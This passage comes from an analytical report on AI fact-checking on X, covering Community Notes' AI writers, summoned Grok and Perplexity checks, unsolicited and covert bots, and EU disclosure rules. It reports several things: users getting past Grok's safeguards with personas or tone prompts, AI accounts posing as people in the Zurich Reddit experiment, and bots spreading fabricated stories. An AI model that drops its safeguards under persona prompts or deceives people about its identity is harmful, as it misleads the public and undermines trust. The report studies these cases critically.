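Miller and colleagues report that the program used 22% of all ratings to produce 52% of displayed notes. Per rating, it got almost four times as many notes displayed as all other writers combined, partly because it deleted weak notes early. On posts where both the program and another writer proposed a note that stayed up, the program's note came first 60% of the time. Its displayed notes got 55% of all note views, or about 13% more views per note than those of other writers.

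### Notes that people and Grok write together

In February 2026, X added collaborative notes, which give people more say in the wording. An experienced volunteer flags a post and Grok drafts a note. Other volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok then decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts up to early May.

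The suggestions improved the notes, with raters scoring the final version higher than the first on average. Notes that went through more revisions improved more. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source but only about 1% of those that expressed a moral judgement. About 5% of suggestions objected to the use of AI at all.

Even so, X displayed just 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. Counting each version as a separate note lowers the rate, but at most about 3% of the posts can have received a displayed collaborative note. The main problem seems to be a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes, and only 41% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The posts may also have been harder cases, since three quarters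 had no other note.

Professional fact-checkers, whom Community Notes has partly replaced, would also like people and AI to share the work, but would divide it differently. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers from organisations that work in 41 countries. Many already used AI and thought it could draft notes, combine several people's contributions or find existing fact-checks. They worried about invented sources, bias and confidently stated errors, and about systems built in one part of the world making mistakes about claims from another.

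The experts interviewed would leave simple cases, such as old photographs presented as new, to volunteers and AI, and give contested or dangerous claims to professionals. Fact-checkers have an obvious interest in this arrangement. Most of the interviews took place before the first AI writer started work, so they are evidence of what experts feared, not of how the notes turned out. Some of the fears look less serious now, since AI notes cite more established news sources than human notes do. But complaints that AI notes miss jokes and misread posts are consistent with the experts' worry about local context.

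### Helpful is not the same as true

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is related to whether it is true but not the same. They may not open the sources, and raters on opposing sides can share a mistaken belief. In 2024 Matthew Allen and colleagues found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes, and the subject had abundant evidence. Miller and colleagues report how often and how quickly the Community Writer's notes appeared, but not how often they were accurate.

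That omission matters because the program learns from approval at nearly every step. Past ratings shape which posts it considers, how Grok writes, which draft it keeps and when it deletes a note. Hackenburg and colleagues found that choosing replies for their effect on opinion can make a model more persuasive and less accurate. Approval from people who usually disagree is a better target than persuasion, and the comparison of screenshots tests the evidence directly. But a note that is wrong in a way most raters find plausible could pass every check except that comparison. Indicator warned early on that the experiment could become "an AI feedback loop". As AI writes more of the notes, more of the ratings used to train later versions will be ratings of AI notes.

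Raters catch some errors. They stopped an AI note that described Donald Trump as a private citizen during his second term as president. But an unapproved draft can still spread. In October 2025, a draft note by the bot Zesty Walnut Grackle wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. X never approved the note, but volunteers could see the draft, and somebody took a screenshot. The claim spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated it in a post he later deleted. According to *Columbia Journalism Review*, the bot eventually corrected itself, after people had publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation.

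### Scarce raters and discouraged writers

Writing notes now takes little effort, so the limit on Community Notes is how many ratings volunteers give. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings, which is about the minimum for display. Writing more notes cannot fix this shortage of ratings and could make it worse. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once the evidence in its favour is stronger than it was for several notes that X displayed earlier. In a replay of past data, this rule would have published 35,945 extra notes, which raters liked about as much as the notes that only X's present rule publishes. It would have published the notes that both rules accepted a median of just 0.9 hours sooner.

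R Street suggests using AI raters, whose ratings would count for less than people's. They would speed up rating but weaken the main safeguard. If models wrote the notes and other models did much of the rating, an error they shared could reach the public with little human review.

It is unclear whether AI is driving human writers away. They still produced between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, and R Street saw no sign that AI was displacing them. Miller and colleagues also call AI notes an addition to human ones. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal.

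Their own figures leave room for doubt, however. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, as in June, everyone else wrote 0.48 × 1.86, or about 89% of the old total, and helpful notes by people fell by at least a tenth. Volunteers may have seen a good AI note and moved on to other posts. But Laprevotte cites evidence that people whose first note appears in public are much more likely to write again, so a fast program that gets to the easy notes first could slowly reduce the supply of new volunteers. This would matter most for fast-moving stories and posts that need local knowledge, where human notes still do well.

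### Little of this is aimed at influence operations

Community Notes responds to posts that users find misleading, whoever wrote them. Most influence operations' own posts reach few real people, so few users request notes on them. The system is therefore better suited to correcting ordinary users who repeat an operation's claim.

The little direct evidence available comes from Alice, a company that sells security services. It examined 2,018 posts linked to the Pravda network and found Community Notes on 156 of them. About 12% of those notes (fewer than 20) supported the network's content, and more than half of these showed signs of coordination or deception, such as identical wording under different posts. The figures don't show how many of these notes X displayed, but they suggest that an operation can try to use notes to support its own content. Operations could also target the ratings.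 In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could keep chosen notes from appearing.

X's rules for AI writers also encourage them to choose easy targets. How many notes an account may submit depends on its hit rate, which is its displayed notes minus those judged not helpful, divided by all its notes. At 20% it can submit 500 a day, at 10% 50, and at 3% about nine. Below 5% it also loses access to every feed except the smallest. These limits protect raters from spam, but they penalise a writer that takes on divisive political claims, on which raters rarely agree. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a bot that takes on only such claims. It declines most posts, and Mahadevan expects its helpfulness rating to be low.

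In R Street's data, 15.8% of AI notes on politics were shown publicly, compared with 5.7% of human ones, though here too the AI accounts had an advantage because they worked on posts that users had already questioned. A neutral tone and good sources probably help a note win support from both sides. But some accurate notes about a state-backed falsehood will stay hidden because one side wants to believe the falsehood.

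X answers its critics that people remain in charge. Keith Coleman, the X executive responsible for Community Notes, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", and the company stresses in its paper that neither X nor an AI decides which notes appear. That is true of the final step, and it is a safeguard that an unsolicited bot or a chatbot's public reply lacks. The company also publishes the program's code, so outsiders can inspect how it selects notes. But volunteers can rate only the notes that somebody proposes, and on 42% of the posts with a helpful note, every proposal came from an AI. In most of those cases, models belonging to the platform's owner had selected the post and written the note before any volunteer could vote.

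## Records of people asking Grok and Perplexity to check posts

Anyone on X can reply to a post, tag Grok and ask whether the post is true. Grok answers in public, usually within minutes, and no volunteer rates the answer before it appears. The AI search company Perplexity has a bot on X that works the same way. These exchanges leave a public record that researchers can study without recruiting participants.

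The records show who asked, what the bot answered and how many views the answer got, but not whether anyone believed the answer. They leave out private checks, such as those made with the button on X that opens an explanation from Grok on the user's own screen. They also include some insincere requests, since a user who asks Grok whether a post is true may just be mocking the person who wrote it.

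### How many people ask, and which bot they choose

The largest count comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), a working paper whose figures have changed between versions. The newest version, from September 2026, is titled *Fact-checking using AI*. It counts 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). That is about 190,000 a month, roughly three times the number of Community Notes that volunteers write.

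According to the February 2026 version, requests for fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Other researchers define such requests differently and find a larger share for Grok. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used a language model to sort 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 by purpose and found that 17.8% were attempts to verify something. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 21.7% of 41,735 English-language exchanges from later that year. In all three counts, most interactions had another purpose, such as getting general information, opinions or jokes.

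The February version also found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Grok, like Perplexity, was more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research had found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and crowds.

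The verdict could still depend on which bot a user tagged. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the post true and the other called it false. Posts rated by both bots may be unusually contentious, however, because somebody had asked both about them.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts. In the newest version of the paper, which covers 188 of these posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). No system could have scored close to 100%, because when two fact-checkers disagree about a post, it can match at most one of them.

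The February version, based on 100 posts, was less favourable to Grok. The bot agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, significantly less than the 64.0% of the time that fact-checkers agreed with each other. Both samples are small, and an agreement rate doesn't measure how serious the disagreements are. Calling a misleading post false, for example, is a smaller mistake than calling a false post true. The evidence suggests that Grok was not far below professional standards on ordinary posts, but it doesn't show that Grok was as reliable as the fact-checkers.

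*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites the first version of the paper, in which the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had labeled misleading. Some of these cases are not real disagreements, because a post can be accurate in its main claim and still need a note. Wack and Warren looked at notes that X had displayed on posts Grok rated true, and 37.4% of them dealt with missing context, framing or minor details without disputing the main claim.

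Readers often can't check Grok's reasoning. Only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. But ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes accurate wartime replies that cited Factnameh, a professional Persian-language fact-checker. At other times Grok missed manipulated content, much as DFRLab had found in the 2025 war between Israel and Iran.

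### What happens when readers know the model's name

Because public records don't show whether fact-checks persuade people, Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, their responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

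The comparison with professional fact-checks is rough because it is between separate studies. The naming result is more useful to a developer. Perplexity is also an AI, so people were probably reacting to what they associated with Grok in particular. A company could therefore write an accurate correction and still lose part of its audience because of its own reputation.

A bot that replies from its own account can hardly hide its name. People who choose which bot to ask may avoid the problem, since they presumably pick one they trust. But bystanders also see public replies, so a Democrat who would have asked Perplexity may read Grok's answer to a Republican.

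### Small audiences and late questions

Few people other than the requester see a chatbot's fact-check. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median reply from Grok had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. The posts that people asked about had far larger audiences. Those without a Community Note averaged almost a million views, although a few viral posts account for much of that average.

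People also respond to Grok less than they do to each other. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, analysed about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok. Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same thread. Users still often asked it to settle political arguments, including some that no fact-check could resolve. One user asked which of three candidates a Nigerian voter should choose on competence and credibility, and Grok picked Peter Obi.

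Grok's median response time was 2.7 minutes in spring 2025 and about one minute by early 2026. But users who wanted to verify a post asked a median of six hours after it appeared, by which time a misleading post has usually had about half of its early reposts. A faster model would barely shorten the total delay, because most of it comes before anyone asks.

Among posts that eventually got a helpful Community Note, users had asked Grok before the note appeared in 85.7% of cases. Bobek and colleagues studied 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about. Only 4.9% had a note of any kind, and fewer than 1% had a helpful one. Even among posts that users wanted to verify, only 2.2% had a helpful note. Grok's checks therefore cover many posts that Community Notes miss, though each answer reaches very few people.

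### Doubted posts that Grok called true

Fact-checkers mostly look for false claims, but users also doubt true ones. Wack and Warren studied a random sample of 47,899 requests for Grok to verify posts, made in January and February 2026. They focused on posts that started a thread and were still online. Grok judged 19,042 of these posts true or false, and called 51.4% of those true.

Community Notes cannot help with true posts that people doubt. Volunteers can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X's code never shows such notes to the public, however highly raters score them. Volunteers had written 2,981 of these notes on the posts in the sample. Professional fact-checkers seldom rate claims as true. In a dataset covering 39 organisations, 8% of their verdicts were "true". Confirming accurate posts is useful because people tend to reject true news more often than they accept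 false news. Grok does this far more often than Community Notes or professional fact-checkers.

The result also gives a rough idea of how much users help a checker by choosing which posts it checks. Grok's verdicts suggest that about half of the posts users question are false, a far higher share than on the platform as a whole. A checker's corrections of these posts would therefore be right much more often than its corrections of posts picked at random from the platform.

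Both conclusions rely on Grok's verdicts. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of them. Where the Perplexity model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. That rules out a bot that approves or rejects everything, but two models that search the same web can make the same mistake. The 51.4% figure also excludes the 22% of answered posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict or declined to judge.

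Insincere requests seem to matter less. A language model classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, and excluding them raised the share of true posts only to 53.2%. It is harder to tell how many users asked because they doubted the post, since some may have wanted Grok to confirm a claim they already liked, perhaps to win an argument.

### Do corrections from Grok draw fewer insults?

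People who correct strangers online risk abuse, which may discourage them from trying. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, examined 100 replies to false claims on subjects such as vaccines and election fraud. Users wrote the correction themselves in 50 replies and invoked Grok in the other 50. Within 24 hours, 36 of the corrections users wrote themselves had drawn at least one personal attack on the author, compared with none of the replies that invoked Grok.

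The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it might come from how the study chose and compared the replies. Users decided whether to involve Grok, and those who wrote their own corrections instead may have been blunter or already in an argument. The Grok group also included people who had only asked whether the claim was true. People who ask a question aren't accusing anyone of lying, so they may draw fewer insults whoever answers.

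The selection rule may have widened the gap further. The sample included only corrections that had received at least one response. If a user had tagged Grok, its answer could count as that response, even if no human had responded. A correction in a user's own words generally needed a response from another person, who was often hostile.

The study suggests only that people who tag Grok receive less abuse than people who argue directly. A fair test of whether tagging Grok reduces abuse would randomly assign the same correction to appear either in a user's own words or as Grok's answer. If users still received less abuse when the correction came from Grok, that would support summoned checks, because more people might be willing to challenge a false post.

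### Whether Grok displaces human notes

Users have been able to summon Grok on X since March 2025. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the previous three months to project how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. Indicator reports that the numbers of notes, ratings, contributors and requests for notes all fell significantly below that projection over the next three months. Renault and colleagues noticed a similar drop in proposed notes. They suspect that chatbots may be replacing notes more than complementing them, but acknowledge that their paper provides no evidence that Grok caused the decline.

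The explanation is plausible, since asking Grok takes seconds and gets an answer, while most requests for a note lead to nothing. But a projection from three months of data attributes to Grok the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had already been falling since May 2024, ten months before Grok's arrival, and that new authors had become less likely to write a second note.

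X also had an outage in May 2025, when it briefly stopped showing notes and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. This happened within the three months after Grok's arrival, so it may account for some of the decline that Zhou and Hou measured.

Comparing individual posts also leaves open whether Grok displaces Community Notes. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users summoned Grok under a post and whether the post got a note request or a helpful note. If Grok's answers satisfied people who would otherwise have turned to Community Notes, one might expect fewer notes on those posts. But controversial posts attract both Grok queries and notes, which could hide some displacement even though the researchers allowed for each post's popularity.

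The effect would also depend on who left. Since 2024, the top 1% of note authors have written 36% of all helpful notes. Losing a few hundred of them might do more damage than losing thousands of casual users who request notes, and it is unclear why these top authors volunteer. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared people whose first note had narrowly passed or missed the threshold for display. Having the note displayed raised the chance of writing another by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the result was not statistically significant. X could measure the effect of Grok on note writing much better by temporarily disabling its public replies for a random set of posts and counting the notes that followed.

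### When the user asks first

Asking a bot to check a post is the closest everyday equivalent of the experiments in which people agreed to discuss a belief with an AI. The person who tags the bot has a question and wants to read the answer, which largely avoids the problem of people scrolling past corrections. The exchange is also less intrusive for the person who asked, though the person who wrote the disputed post has not agreed to it.

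A user has to doubt a post, or at least wonder about it, before asking a bot to check it. Someone who believes a fabricated video has little reason to ask. The people who ask are also fairly active on X. More than three quarters of those in the study by Mei and colleagues had posted at least 1,000 times, so people who only read their feeds are probably less likely to ask.

Most people who ask Grok to check posts may not do so regularly. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users appeared in their data only once. That probably overstates the share who asked Grok only once, because a random sample of exchanges misses most of a person's other requests. Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that tagged it in late 2025, and at busy times X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers.

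Influence operations make the problem worse, since few real people may see an operation's own posts and question them. Operators can also summon the bot themselves. Migliarini and colleagues found that users could get around Grok's safeguards by giving it a persona or setting a tone for it to copy. An operator could use either method to get a convenient answer and then share a screenshot of it. The public records wouldn't show that the person asking was part of an operation.

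The requests may be more useful for finding posts that need checking than the answers are for correcting them. Indicator runs a public tracker of the posts that attract the most English-language fact-checking requests to Grok, because a burst of requests often points to a viral falsehood or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok replies. X already uses such requests to help choose posts for AI note writers. One user's request can therefore lead to a note that everyone sees, while Grok's direct reply might reach a few dozen people. But a rumour would produce no requests if it spread only among people who believed it.

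## Unsolicited bots, covert campaigns and the rules on disclosure

People ask Grok for an answer by tagging it under a post, whereas an unsolicited bot picks its own targets, who may not want to hear from it. Experiments with uninvited messages have mostly found small effects. Outside research, several of the best-documented attempts to answer hostile propaganda relied on fake identities, and some spread falsehoods of their own.

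### Bots that recommended the news

In *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) used bots to recommend news instead of correcting anyone. They argued that most people's problem is seeing hardly any news, not too much misinformation. Someone who follows a news account will keep getting news in their feed.

The researchers selected 28,457 American Twitter users who posted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle, and randomly assigned them to get no replies, replies from accounts that looked like men, or replies from accounts that looked like women. For two weeks in early 2023, a program checked everyone's posts every eight hours for any of 1,763 keywords. If a user in a treatment group had used one, one of 28 bots replied, at most once a day. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote an opening remark about the user's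 post. The rest of the reply was fixed text that linked to, for example, the sports section of a reliable and politically balanced outlet, and suggested following that outlet.

The bots sent 28,211 replies. Users who received at least one reply followed about 0.7 more news accounts than the control group. Those who received replies from the female-looking accounts also liked slightly more news posts (0.04 standard deviations). When the researchers compared the groups as originally assigned, including people who never got a reply, only two of ten comparisons were significant. The bots did not lead people to share more news or post more about politics. The gains were largely confined to people who already tweeted about politics, while those with little interest in politics, who had the most to gain, barely responded.

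*Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* gives some reason to think the extra follows were worthwhile. Askari and colleagues suggest that a stronger model might have achieved more, but GPT-2 wrote only the small talk, which was the least important part of the message. The low dose probably mattered more, since over a third of the sample posted nothing during the experiment that could have triggered a reply.

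The bots had human names and faces. Their profiles said that researchers at the University of California, Davis, ran them to share factual news. Askari and colleagues say this explicitly identified the accounts as bots, but the profile text they quote doesn't use the word "bot", and anyone who read only the reply would not have seen that text.

### Uninvited corrections and adverts

Correcting people who share false news may lead them to share worse content. MIT News describes an experiment by Mohsen Mosleh, Cameron Martel and colleagues on 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. After another account corrected them, these users retweeted news that was lower in quality and more partisan, and their retweets contained more toxic language. The changes over the next day were small, at about 1% for quality and 3% for toxicity. The experiment measured only the effect on the people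 corrected, not on onlookers, who may have learned something.

Replies can affect onlookers differently. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 model-written replies under Polish tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees. Engagement fell by more than 20% on tweets with at least ten views. That is encouraging for anyone using bots to limit a post's spread, but these replies answered abuse, and engagement with a false claim that readers find plausible may be harder to reduce.

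A developer could also buy adverts, which are unsolicited but don't single anybody out. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) showed adverts to 28,582 X users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The adverts recommended either a health institution or a health influencer, and their wording was either neutral or appealed to the reader's independence. The version that recommended a well-known institution and appealed to independence got significantly more clicks than the other three. Even so, few people clicked and advertising on X was expensive, so the researchers concluded that the method was not cost-effective.

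### Two bots built to take a side

In May 2023, an account called CounterCloud produced short, well-written rebuttals to tweets by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the Russian embassy and Chinese news outlets. According to WIRED's *Researcher builds anti-Russia AI disinformation machine for $400*, an anonymous developer using the name Nea Paw created it to show how cheap AI disinformation had become. Paw never posted the rebuttals publicly but gave them to WIRED.

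Paw's video about the project describes a system that collected articles from a list of news feeds and used a "gatekeeper" module to select those worth answering. A model then wrote a counter-article under the name of an invented journalist, with a photograph and biography. Some of the counter-articles contained made-up stories and historical events. Paw soon found that answering one article at a time was not enough, and gave the system an ideology, with one set of narratives to promote and another to oppose.

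In *Hacking Reality*, a conference talk about the project, Banias (2023) argued that it "proves mass AI-powered disinformation is possible". The project shows only that one person could mass-produce the content. The public never saw the posts, so it did not test whether they would persuade anyone or how soon a platform would remove them. Paw's estimate that 90% of the output was convincing was a personal judgement. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik has since run a fully autonomous operation that moved opinion in the intended direction, but only on a simulated platform.

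CounterCloud is still relevant to honest counterspeech because a legitimate system would need most of the same parts: a feed of hostile content, a filter, a model and a way to post. Only the instructions would have to change, and readers of the replies could not see those instructions.

A bot called FactFinderAI did post in public. It dated from the start of the war in Gaza in October 2023 and was meant to counter misinformation about Israel, according to an investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reported in Arab News' *Israeli-designed AI bot publishes pro-Palestinian messages*. The bot had about 3,800 followers and mainly replied to other people's posts. But some of its replies called Israeli soldiers "white colonizers in apartheid Israel" and directed readers to a charity for Palestinians.

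It also made factual errors. The New Arab's *Israeli 'propaganda' AI bot turns itself into 'pro-Palestine machine'* (2025) reports that the bot denied the killing of an Israeli family in the Hamas attack of 7 October and claimed that Hamas still held captives who had already been released. In a post quoted by Dawn, Omer Benjakob, who wrote the Haaretz article, blamed a lack of "strong editorial guardrails".

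These reports all rest on the same investigation, and a few striking errors don't establish an error rate. The cause of the errors is also unclear. A bot that mostly replies to other people's posts might pick up their framing, but that is a guess. The case shows that a bot can publicly contradict its purpose before its operators stop it.

However, a fact-checker that never contradicted its sponsor would not deserve much trust, so an honest one will sometimes embarrass its sponsor. That does not excuse the false statements about captives and a murdered family.

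The sponsor's identity remains uncertain. Middle East Eye reports that the watchdog FakeReporter linked the bot to pro-Israel activists and to another AI project, but nobody has established whether the Israeli government was involved.

### Governments that answered in secret

The US military's campaign against a Chinese vaccine began as a response to disinformation. In March 2020, Chinese officials claimed without evidence that an American service member might have brought COVID-19 to Wuhan. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) reports that the military responded with at least 300 fake accounts on X, many posing as Filipinos, which attacked Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the military spread the claim among Muslims that China's vaccine contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac has denied.

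These messages did not correct the false story about Wuhan. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," a senior officer told Reuters. The World Health Organization approved the vaccine, which was the main one available in the Philippines for about a year.

At least six senior State Department officials objected, but a secret order from 2019 allowed commanders to bypass them. In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook staff had easily identified the accounts. The campaign continued until the Biden administration ordered the military to stop in spring 2021, and some posts appeared after that.

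Reuters interviewed more than two dozen people, and a senior defence official confirmed the campaign, so the account of how it was run is well supported. The evidence of harm is much weaker. Only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated by June 2021, but an earlier controversy over a dengue vaccine had already damaged public confidence. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether the posts caused any deaths. The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US 'Anti-Vax' Influence Campaign* (2024) reports that the Philippine health department asked for an investigation after the campaign was exposed.

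Some of the same accounts appear in Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022), a study of pro-Western networks that Twitter and Meta had removed. The study covers almost five years of covert campaigns aimed at Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arab world. The accounts used computer-generated faces, ran sham news outlets and tried to start hashtag campaigns, as Russian and Chinese operations had. One sham outlet, Vostochnaya Pravda, claimed to debunk myths about Central Asia and share "absolute facts".

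Few people responded to the tweets, which averaged 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and the two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their connection to the US military. Hiding the sponsor clearly did not guarantee an audience, but these figures don't prove that openness attracted followers, since the open accounts may have been older or better funded.

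The campaigns' biggest successes on Facebook were two videos with hundreds of thousands of views each. One showed an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert and had no political content.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been secretly testing AI on its users. Over several months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some comments used invented identities, such as that of a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. To tailor some of the arguments, the researchers also used a model to guess personal details about the person they were replying to, such as age and politics, from that person's past posts.

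The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Reddit as a whole relies on custom, and *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes a community code under which developers should put "bot" in the account's name. After a public outcry and Reddit's threat of legal action, the Zurich researchers decided not to publish their results.

A draft of the study reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments. If that is right, AI can persuade real users and not only paid survey participants. But everyone who started a discussion on the forum had asked to hear opposing arguments, so their reactions are a poor guide to how strangers elsewhere would react. The researchers also ran no accounts that disclosed they were AI, so the experiment cannot show that secrecy made the comments more persuasive.

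### Exposure and imitation

These cases are known because somebody exposed them. The list would not include a covert campaign that worked and stayed hidden, so it cannot show how often such campaigns fail, though it does show the damage exposure can do.

Public health experts told Reuters that distrust of one vaccine can spread to others, including the American vaccines that reached the Philippines later. Exposing a covert campaign also helps the opponent. China's foreign ministry responded to Reuters by repeating its long-standing accusation that the US government manipulates social media, and this time it had a real example. If an AI developer were caught running hidden accounts, people would have good reason to doubt its labelled corrections too, and perhaps its chatbot's ordinary answers.

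Secrecy also removes a check on what the accounts post, because an organisation that has to sign its messages has more reason to verify them. The military used pork rumours partly because nobody could publicly hold it responsible for them. An official spokesperson who made the same claim would have faced questions about it.

A network of fake citizens posting accurate information about vaccines would still be an influence operation, and the platforms would have grounds to remove it. Twitter took down the pro-Western accounts for "platform manipulation and spam" and Meta took them down for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", both of which apply whether or not the posts are true.

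### The rules a developer would have to follow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit customers from using their models for covert influence operations. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies also rule out political campaigning and lobbying, which could prohibit a bot that defended one candidate against false claims, even if its replies were accurate. Google forbids people to pass off AI output as human work in order to deceive. These policies are written for customers, but a developer could hardly justify running a bot that its own policies would prohibit a customer from using.

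Platforms also restrict automated replies. X's long-standing automation rules bar replies triggered by keyword searches alone, and recipients must have shown that they want to be contacted. A bot that searched for a rumour and answered everyone who repeated it would break both rules. An outside developer would therefore need X's permission to run one, and X already has its own fact-checking bot.

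Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act imposes two relevant duties. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both.

| Situation | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system interacts directly with people | The provider of the system | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI | This is already obvious to a reasonably attentive person |
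| AI-written text informs the public about a matter of public interest | Whoever uses the system to publish the text | Disclose that AI generated the text | A human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility |

A bot that argued with strangers would normally have to disclose that it was AI. An AI-written prebunking article would not need this disclosure if an editor had checked it and an organisation took responsibility for it. Community Notes might not qualify for this exception, because volunteers review and rate each note but none of them takes editorial responsibility for it.

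The exception is reasonable, since readers can hold a named editor responsible. But review has to involve more than quickly approving a queue of drafts. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), which describes a system for writing such replies automatically, warns that deployment could amplify the original message or cause a backlash, and calls for human oversight.

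Article 50 also leaves a gap because it requires people to disclose that a machine is writing, but not who sponsors it. FactFinderAI had "AI" in its name, so users could guess that a program was writing, but they could not tell who had built it or why. For counterspeech, the sponsor's identity is often more useful, because readers can then consider what interest might lie behind the correction.

### What honesty costs

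Labelling a bot as AI does not seem to make it much less persuasive, at least in the conversations Boissin's team tested. But someone who gets an unwanted reply may take the label as a reason to ignore the reply.

Naming the company could reduce readers' trust more, judging by the partisan reactions to Grok's name. A developer could limit this by letting a trusted local organisation review the corrections and publish them under its own name, as long as the developer's role was also public. A health ministry or an election office could do this, and would have to answer for any mistakes.

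## What follows when one company's model judges what is true

If a health ministry and an election office each signed corrections drafted by the same model, both would share its mistakes. Epistemic centralization means that a few systems or owners make most of the judgments about what is true. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, associate it with AI "oracles", which people consult instead of weighing sources themselves.

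The argument against letting a company's model play this role has four premises:

- Many people rely on a few models to tell them what is true.
- A model's mistake reaches everyone who relies on it, and other models often make the same one.
- The model's owner can change its verdicts.
- Users cannot easily notice such a change or contest a verdict.

If all of these hold, a few companies have power over public belief that nobody gave them and few people can check. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) adds that it is unclear who would be responsible for the results. The argument holds even if the models are accurate on average, because a checker that is right 95% of the time could still be wrong about a story that decides an election.

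### How much people rely on a few models

Marchal and colleagues point out that everyone depends on others for most of what they know, because nobody has time to master every subject. This dependence becomes a concern when people rely on too few sources. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes mass media as an earlier form of centralized authority that search engines, recommendation systems and users' own posts later partly dispersed. If a few language models become the main way people get information, they will concentrate that authority again.

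This has only partly happened on X. People ask Grok and Perplexity for about 190,000 fact-checks a month, but few others see each answer. Private chatbot conversations probably matter more, but outsiders can't count them. Models also reach people who never use a chatbot. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of recent US news articles, so a reader who checks a chatbot's answer against a newspaper may be checking it against text from a similar model.

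### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Consulting several models would largely solve the problem if their mistakes were independent. Suppose three checkers each misjudge 5% of claims and decide by majority vote. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same claim. If their errors are independent, this happens on 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, of claims. If they always err together, the majority is wrong on 5% of claims, the same as a single checker.

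Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

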